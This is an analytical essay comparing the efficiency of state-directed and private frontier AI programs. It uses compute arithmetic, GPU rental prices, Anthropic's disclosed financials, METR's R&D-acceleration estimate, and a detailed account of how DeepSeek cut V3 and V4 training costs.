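# Could state-directed AI programs match private labs' efficiency at the frontier?

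## What efficiency means for a frontier AI program

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them, and the largest companies spend billions of dollars a year doing so. Governments also want frontier models for defence, intelligence and science, or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Some pursue them through state-directed programs, whose goals and main funding come from a government, regardless of who does the work. Whether these programs can be as efficient as private labs depends a good deal on what one counts as output and cost. Efficiency here means capability per dollar, or what a program's models can do divided by everything spent to produce them.

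### Four forms of state direction

A government can run the laboratory itself, with its own employees and under its own hiring and purchasing rules. This is unusual even in American government science. Only one of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, works this way, according to *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, by the laboratory's director, Anderson. Anderson, who is promoting his own institution, argues that government operation lets a laboratory act as an unbiased adviser and keep legal, financial and purchasing staff in-house.

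At the other 16 laboratories, the government owns the site and a contractor runs it. They are among the 41 contractor-run American research centers that *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo 2026) describes for the US Congress. Such centers date from the Second World War, when many people thought that inflexible federal rules kept scientists away. Because the contractor is the employer, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. The centers can get access to sensitive government data, and in return they may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An agency that wants to found a new center must also determine that neither the government nor the private sector can already do the work effectively. This test would be hard to meet for frontier AI because companies already build the models, so the agency would have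 to identify something they cannot supply, such as work on classified data.

The third form is a publicly funded institute or a consortium of universities. The US military's 15 university-affiliated research centers are a version of this. They must include education in their mission and have more freedom to compete for outside contracts. Gallo reports that federal funding per center in 2023 ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

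Finally, a government can pay companies by buying access to their models, commissioning new ones or subsidizing their computing. It then benefits from the companies' staff and fast purchasing without having to develop its own, but it pays their profit margin and has less say over what they work on next.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Models are usually compared by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Scores per dollar can be the wrong measure for a state-directed program, because they reflect the drawbacks of the program's choices but not the benefits. A program that works in secret may have to keep its data and machines apart from commercial services, which takes extra money and time. A program committed to openness may publish its training data and so give up any data it cannot lawfully share. A model for materials science may be very useful to chemists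 and mediocre at everything else.

A program that falls behind could use this argument to claim afterwards that it was aiming at something else. It seems fair to credit a program for secrecy, openness or scientific use only if its sponsors asked for them at the start.

Benchmarks distort comparisons between commercial models as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) points out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run, so a rising top score can hide a poor return per dollar.

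### The arithmetic of a training run

Capability per dollar splits into three factors:

capability per dollar = computation bought per dollar × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

Developers train most AI models on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once, and measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Computation bought per dollar is the number of FLOP the chips could do at peak speed for each dollar spent. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields, and it improves with better methods and data.

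A simple rule gives the computation that a run needs. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers it learns, and it learns them from text cut into tokens, which are often parts of words. Training takes roughly

6 × active parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, uses 2 FLOP because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, uses about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. The estimate leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. This term is small for most training but matters when the texts are very long, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes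 it in its formula.

The rule counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Beam, a model from the American company Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of learning, so the rule yields 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give a figure about 21 times as high.

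Now take an invented model with 10 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens. It needs

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose the developer rents chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% utilization. Each chip then does 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 417,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour). At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $833,000. At 20% utilization, training the same model takes twice as many GPU-hours and costs $1.67 million.

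Runs of this size exist. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes compute estimates for several real models. One has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100s, which the Commission, assuming 50% utilization, estimates at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Frontier runs are far larger. The largest recorded by the research institute Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 800 times as much as the invented example, and would cost around $700 million at the example's prices.

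### How far each factor moves the bill

The $2 hourly rate is a round number, and it was low by late 2026. The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The invented run would cost about $710,000 at the lowest of these prices and $1.47 million at the highest, though they are different kinds of price. A public body that needs a year to approve a contract is exposed to such swings.

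Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips that are purchased rather than rented has bought about 49% more peak performance each year. The differences between chips are larger. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, and one of Google's own chips offered nearly six times as much. Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay. This favors Google in the comparison, but Google does have that cost advantage over a government that buys from Nvidia.

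Utilization varies less, and there is little reason to think private ownership guarantees that it will be high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of large clusters inside Nvidia. Training jobs there averaged about 20% over two weeks, against the 35–50% that engineers consider healthy, and only about a fifth of the workloads reported the figure. One job on 288 chips reported 54% because its software had miscounted the model's operations; hardware counters showed 26%. Self-reported utilization therefore calls for some caution, whoever reports it. Breakdowns also waste computing time. According to *MoFa* (2025), Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, suffered 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, and engineers had to restart from the last saved state after each one.

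Algorithmic efficiency has by far the widest range. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the computation used to train them. They then estimated how much of the remaining variation in scores depended on the release date and the developer. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same result. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were about 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

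At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of computation used. If they are right, a government with mediocre methods could partly compensate by spending more on computation, while a small program's success would depend on its methods. But their estimate is based on scores from a single benchmark for only two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models at the start and end of the period studied.

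Their estimates also show why dividing scores by dollars is misleading. Ten times the computation multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. Later points cost far more than early ones, so a small, weak model will nearly always look like the better bargain. Comparing two programs is meaningful only if their models are about equally capable.

### The final run and the whole program

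The $833,000 in the example pays for one successful training run. Developers have to pay for other things first, and these usually cost much more.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million, of which final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they keep chips less busy than final runs do, with more failed jobs and idle time.

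*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the combined cost of hardware, energy and staff for the models it examined.

Applied to the invented model, these proportions give a total cost nearly 17 times that of the final run. If the final run is 10% of the computing budget, that budget is $8.3 million. If staff are 40% of the total, the total is about $13.9 million, excluding the cost of buying or licensing data. The widely quoted $5.6 million for a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek covers only the final run. Official counts of computation can also be narrow. The European Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results they discard.

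Post-training, which follows pretraining and makes a model useful at particular tasks, can also take more compute than the 6 × parameters × tokens rule suggests. Reflection AI used 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks for one stage of post-training. That is about 7 million GPU-hours if all the chips ran throughout, whereas Beam's pretraining would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours on the slower chips in the example.

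Marginal cost is the price of one more run, and program cost is the price of everything needed to be able to do it. The two can rank the same laboratories in opposite order. For example, a pioneer might spend $13 million on research and then train each model for $400,000, while a follower spends $2 million up front and $800,000 per model. The pioneer's marginal cost is half the follower's, but its first model brings its total spending to $13.4 million, compared with $2.8 million for the follower, and the totals become equal only at about the 28th model. A national laboratory whose supercomputer is already paid for is an extreme case, since another run may cost it little more than electricity. That marginal cost is relevant to a director deciding whether to start the run, but a legislature deciding whether to found the program needs the program cost.

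### Following and leading

The follower's $2 million is plausible. A laboratory at the frontier has to choose among many promising methods without knowing which will work in a large model. Small tests are an imperfect guide, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improvements in method save far more computation at large scale than at small scale. Leading laboratories therefore pay for long series of experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on preparing for a large run: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing."

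Later developers can skip much of this. According to Denain and Wu, they can read publications, hear rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train on text it produces, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible saves money. If followers catch up this way, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Three companies are too few to settle whether the pattern holds. Distillation also makes it harder to compare methods, because a developer that learns from someone else's model looks efficient partly thanks to computation that the other developer paid for.

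A classified program can still follow other labs, because it can read everyone else's papers while publishing none of its own. But following cannot give it a capability that nobody else has yet, and for some governments, getting one is the program's whole purpose.

Waiting makes models cheaper too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain in computing efficiency at four- or fivefold, with an uncertainty range from almost no gain to tenfold. Combined with 49% more performance per dollar of chips, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to between $13 million and $17 million a year later, although 2026 rental prices show that the hardware saving is not assured. The delay need not be long. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for cyber tasks matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according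 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A state-directed program that matches last year's frontier at a sixth of last year's price may therefore have only kept up with the general trend, and the proper comparison is with what a private follower would pay for the same model on the same date.

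## What a private frontier laboratory spends and what it gets

Most private laboratories publish little about what they spend. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in October 2026 because American law requires this before a company can sell shares on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave results up to June, and an amendment of November 2 added July to September. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, are less complete and come mostly from press reports and outside estimates.

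### Anthropic's accounts

Computing is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

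The table below compares these costs with the revenue and operating results reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter, and the table uses this ratio to divide the first half into quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating expenses | Operating result |
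| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $3.0bn | −$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.5bn | $5.0bn | +$1.0bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | nearly $10bn | over $7.5bn | −$0.6bn |

The net loss that made headlines was far larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose along with the company's. The charge involved no spending on chips or staff, so operating expenses are the better measure of what the company's models cost.

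Stock awards are a real cost, even though they use no cash. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result that leaves out stock pay and non-cash charitable donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the adjusted margin for the third quarter as 15%, a profit of about $2.5 billion. That is $3.1 billion better than the $567 million operating loss. Donations account for $2.0 billion of the difference, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion of stock pay, or about $200,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees in three months. A government that wanted the same people would have to pay them the equivalent in cash, so a comparison that ignored stock pay would understate the private laboratory's costs. Stock pay is still much smaller than Anthropic's computing bill, which came to about $1.9 million per employee for the quarter.

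### Separating development from service

A laboratory that sells its models needs chips both to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers (serving, or inference). Only development belongs in the cost of a capability, since customers pay for serving. Anthropic's compute expense appears to cover both. In the first quarter of 2025 it was $2.51 per dollar of revenue, according to Parekh, which is far too much for serving alone.

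Epoch AI estimated how Anthropic's spending was divided in 2025, using reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treats as all its computing for research and development. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) was about 40%, so serving its models cost the other 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

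That total is probably too low. Epoch AI derived it from a projection that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, and The Information described that projection as optimistic. Parekh gives a loss of $7.7 billion for the year even without the charge for the notes, although the two measures cover slightly different costs.

Serving costs have since fallen as a share of revenue. They used to take 60 cents of each dollar, but in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar on all its computing, including research.

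The most detailed breakdown of OpenAI's computing expenses is still the one for 2024, in which final training runs took about a tenth of research computing. Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's total computing expenses, then estimated the cost of renting chips for the final run of each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. Rental prices were appropriate because OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips at the time. The estimate for final runs excludes the trial runs that developers use to prepare for a large one. Denain and Wu's 2026 follow-up kept the 2024 figure for OpenAI.

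Only totals are available for later years. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI describes that as roughly triple the 2025 budget, which would make the 2025 budget about $17 billion. If both figures are right, research took slightly more than half of OpenAI's computing budget that year, not far from Anthropic's 60%. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar it earned.

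### How the money becomes better models

Revenue from one model can pay for the next. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the time it filed its S-1, and at the end of June it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, infers that the company has spent very little of its investors' money. A laboratory in that position can start a new model without raising money, whereas a public program usually has to ask its legislature for more. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). That is less than its computing commitment for the year, so OpenAI still needs investors.

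Customers also find faults that benchmarks miss. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Other possible causes include a summer lull, and price cuts and discounts that took about $600 million off revenue. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic learned of the problem within months and had a strong reason to fix it. A classified laboratory with a few hundred users would get weaker feedback. But paying customers also push a company to build what they want, and a defence ministry may want something else.

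Stock pay gives employees a share in the company's results. Press reports before the listing suggested a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, and no public employer can offer a stake in anything of comparable value. But money is not the only motive. Anthropic warned investors that staff who had joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. A government with a convincing mission could appeal to such people.

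Private laboratories can also decide quickly. Anthropic's seven founders will control 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. The company's stated commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the October filing and its amendment. Few public bodies could add $6.8 billion to a contract that fast, though the speed doesn't show whether the purchase was a good one.

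### Research with unreleased models

The leading laboratories use their own best models for research, including models they have not yet released. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, which the company calls "closing the loop": AI helps build better AI, which then helps more.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect using internal data that Anthropic gave it access to. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal) about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A lot of valuable work has no clear goal, so the estimate does not mean that progress of every kind has doubled in speed.

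METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could speed up other developers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts METR's figure for AI's share at 80% and argues that the true share is below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

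speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labor here includes work that AI does. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests, so more labor is of limited use without more chips, and vice versa. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has good reason to buy them more chips, and some of the extra speed then comes from the chips.

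By the formula, if progress doubles in speed with the same chips as before, effective labor must have grown about 3.5 times. If research computing has also doubled, effective labor need only have doubled. If research computing has quadrupled, the chips alone multiply the speed by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, so AI accounts for very little of the doubling. Anthropic's total computing bill grows about fourfold a year, but some of that growth went to serving customers.

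The extra chips could also be attributed to AI, if Anthropic bought them only because AI had made them more useful. For a government, this attribution matters less than the total cost. It can buy access to released models, but not to the better ones that a laboratory keeps for itself, and it would still have to pay for the experiments.

Rijo quotes a warning in the November 2 amendment that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On November 10 Anthropic said that it had met the definition. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs and how laboratories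 allocate their computing. Regular figures on allocation would do much to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli.

### What private competition wastes

Anthropic paid more to get computing power quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion, about half its computing bill, on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term ones. If they cost 13% more, the difference would equal the company's operating loss of $567 million.

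Long-term contracts are cheaper but carry a different risk. Anthropic will still have to pay if demand disappoints or better methods reduce the need for chips. It has made commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of spending, it would take more than 22 years to spend that much. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing, most of which the company could not cancel.

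Part of a private lab's spending is profit for its suppliers. Anthropic leases Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years, and presumably pays both companies a margin. Nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These suppliers are often investors too. Amazon, which sells computing to Anthropic, reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter that came mainly from its Anthropic stock. A supplier that owns part of its customer may accept a different price than it would charge a government, so private labs' accounts may not show what a public buyer would pay.

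Laboratories also bid against one another for scarce chips and researchers. In the short run, this mostly raises chip prices and salaries and does little to increase the supply. For society, the extra spending is largely a transfer to chip suppliers and researchers, but it is a cost to each laboratory and to any government that enters the same market.

Private laboratories also duplicate each other's work. OpenAI keeps much of what it learns from its experiments secret, so Anthropic, Google and others have to run their own to answer many of the same questions. Outsiders can't tell how much of this work overlaps, but Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that the company knows things its rivals would value. Some repetition is useful, since laboratories that try different methods are less likely to share a mistake, but probably not all of it is.

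Some of the spending produces a model that few people want. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, one of the models whose final runs together cost roughly $500 million in Epoch AI's breakdown. In April OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed about as well or better on many tasks. OpenAI then trained its next flagship, GPT-5, with less computation than GPT-4.5. A national laboratory that withdrew such an expensive model in under five months could expect hard questions from its legislature, even though any serious research program has failures and OpenAI may well have learned a lot from the episode.

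### Fast or efficient?

Anthropic has become much more efficient as a business. Its computing cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 to 48 cents in five quarters, then rose to nearly 60 cents, partly because of short-term contracts. But revenue depends on prices and demand as well as on what the models can do, so this ratio is a weak measure of capability per dollar.

METR's estimate is more relevant, but it measures speed, not cost. Parekh's ratio implies that Anthropic spent about $940 million on all its computing in the first quarter of 2025, roughly the middle of METR's baseline period. Research computing must have been less than that, so twice as much would be under $1.9 billion, or about a fifth of the bill for the third quarter of 2026. Research probably took more than a fifth of that bill, since it took about 60% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. If so, research spending grew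 faster than the speed of progress, and each improvement cost more than before. Later improvements may be harder to find, in which case a government would face the same rising cost.

Private laboratories are clearly fast and well funded. The case that they are efficient at research is weaker, especially if Mertens and colleagues are right that computation accounts for most of frontier models' performance. A state-directed program with less money and slower purchasing probably could not keep up with Anthropic, but it might still get as much capability per research dollar if its sponsors were willing to wait.

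## DeepSeek: low-cost training without a commercial aim

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer covered the lab's costs for three years, and Liang put research ahead of sales. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, which scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million.

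State-directed programs do not usually aim for profit either. If DeepSeek got that far so cheaply without seeking profit, the lack of a profit motive alone cannot explain why a public program would be inefficient. The strength of this argument depends on what the $5.6 million paid for and how much DeepSeek has in common with a government laboratory.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so it did not actually pay this rent. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to sell in China under American export rules. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, extending the model to handle longer texts took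 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The hours are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That works out to about 340 trillion FLOP a second per chip over 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 34% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Engineers at Nvidia consider 35–50% healthy, so DeepSeek's rate was respectable but not exceptional. An implausibly high rate would have suggested that DeepSeek was hiding GPU-hours. DeepSeek did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so its utilization measured against that peak was only about 17%.

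The total leaves out salaries, earlier research, and the experiments DeepSeek used to choose its architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the cost of training a DeepSeek R1-series model, from whose outputs V3 learned some of its reasoning ability. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing. If the same was true of V3, DeepSeek's research computing for the model would have cost $25 million to $58 million.

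A developer without a cluster also has to get one. If each H800 cost $35,000, including its share of servers and networking, the 2,048 chips would cost $72 million. That is nearly 13 times the notional rent, although the owner could use the chips for other models afterwards.

### R1 and the rest of the bill

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek trained it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that succeed. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that training took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. About 101,000 of these hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, 41,000 to R1 itself and 5,000 to preparing training examples. But R1 started from V3's pretrained parameters, so training both V3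 and R1 would have cost about $5.9 million, not including the research behind them.

At the other extreme, SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. SemiAnalysis based the estimate on its own count of several kinds of chips, not on DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading, and DeepSeek used others to serve its users.

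The $5.6 million is close to a marginal cost, and the $2.5 billion covers years of computing for several purposes, so neither figure is the program cost of V3. A government that wanted to train one copy of V3 could budget near the lower figure. An organization able to invent V3 and then improve on it would cost far more, probably hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How DeepSeek cut the cost

Most of the saving came from using few parameters at a time. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released five months before V3, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than V3 was trained on, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times as much computation as V3 needed. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 was the stronger model.

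V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each expert suits the current token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, along with one shared expert that processes every token. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

This saves little if the router keeps picking the same experts, because the chips that hold them become overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose two experts score 0.62 and 0.60, and only one can be chosen.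 If the first has been overloaded and its adjustment has fallen to −0.03, its total is 0.59 and the second gets the token. The adjustment affects only the choice of expert. The original score still determines the weight of the expert's output, so balancing the load interferes less with what the model learns. DeepSeek kept a much weaker version of the usual penalty to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text.

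Compressed attention memory mainly makes the model cheaper to run. Attention is how a language model relates each token to earlier ones. While generating text, a model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. In V3 this would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, compresses them into 512 numbers and stores another 64 that encode the token's position. The model recovers the keys and values by multiplying the 512 numbers by learned matrices. This shrinks the memory by a factor of about 57. The method helps less in pretraining, but it helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a lot of text.

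The third method was 8-bit arithmetic. The chip can process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The numbers inside a model vary enormously in size, so if a whole table shares one scaling factor, a single very large value can make thousands of small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the signals passing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

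Long sums caused another problem because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. So after every 128 terms, DeepSeek moved the partial sum to a part of the chip that adds in 32-bit precision. It also kept the most sensitive components, including attention and the router, at higher precision. To check the result, it trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' error. The $5.6 million excludes experiments of this kind, which are expensive.

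Finally, DeepSeek kept its chips computing while they exchanged data. In a mixture of experts, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. For V3 these transfers took about as long as the computation itself, so chips that waited for each one would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a batch of text in the forward pass with another in the backward pass, so the chip can compute on one while the other's data travel.

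Links between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 for links within them. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers, crossing the slower link only once per server, and distributed it from there over the faster links. It also wrote low-level code for these transfers, which occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. American export rules had made communication the H800's weak point, so DeepSeek had more to gain from this work than a laboratory with unrestricted chips.

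Training was also stable. Learning never went so wrong that DeepSeek had to return to an earlier saved state and repeat part of the run.

Eight-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication with computation can each improve training efficiency by at most a factor of about two. The low number of active parameters matters more and is the easiest of these choices for another laboratory to copy. DualPipe is harder to reproduce from a published paper because it requires engineers who understand both the model and the chip in detail, and few people do.

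### The V4 models

DeepSeek followed V3 with a larger generation of models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, Pro and Flash. The company added V4.1-Flash in September. The table applies the 6 × active parameters × tokens rule to all three models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
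| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3. The abstract of DeepSeek's V3 report includes the GPU-hours used, but the V4 abstract does not. If DeepSeek's chips had worked at the same rate as for V3, pretraining V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million H800 hours. That would cost $15.7 million at $2 an hour, or $18.5 million at $2.35, the hourly price under a one-year H100 contract in March 2026.

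This estimate probably leaves out more of the total cost than the $5.6 million figure did for V3. V4's training was less stable, with sudden jumps in error that DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. When a jump occurred, one remedy was to temporarily choose experts using a slightly older copy of the parameters, which made training about 20% slower during those periods.

Post-training had also grown. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate them, using more than ten of these specialist models to correct its text. The models practiced computer tasks in isolated virtual workspaces, and one of DeepSeek's clusters managed hundreds of thousands of these at a time.

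The table below compares V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, with the leading private models of the time. The scores are percentages that DeepSeek reported.

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
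| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Apex (difficult mathematics) | 38.3 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.6 |

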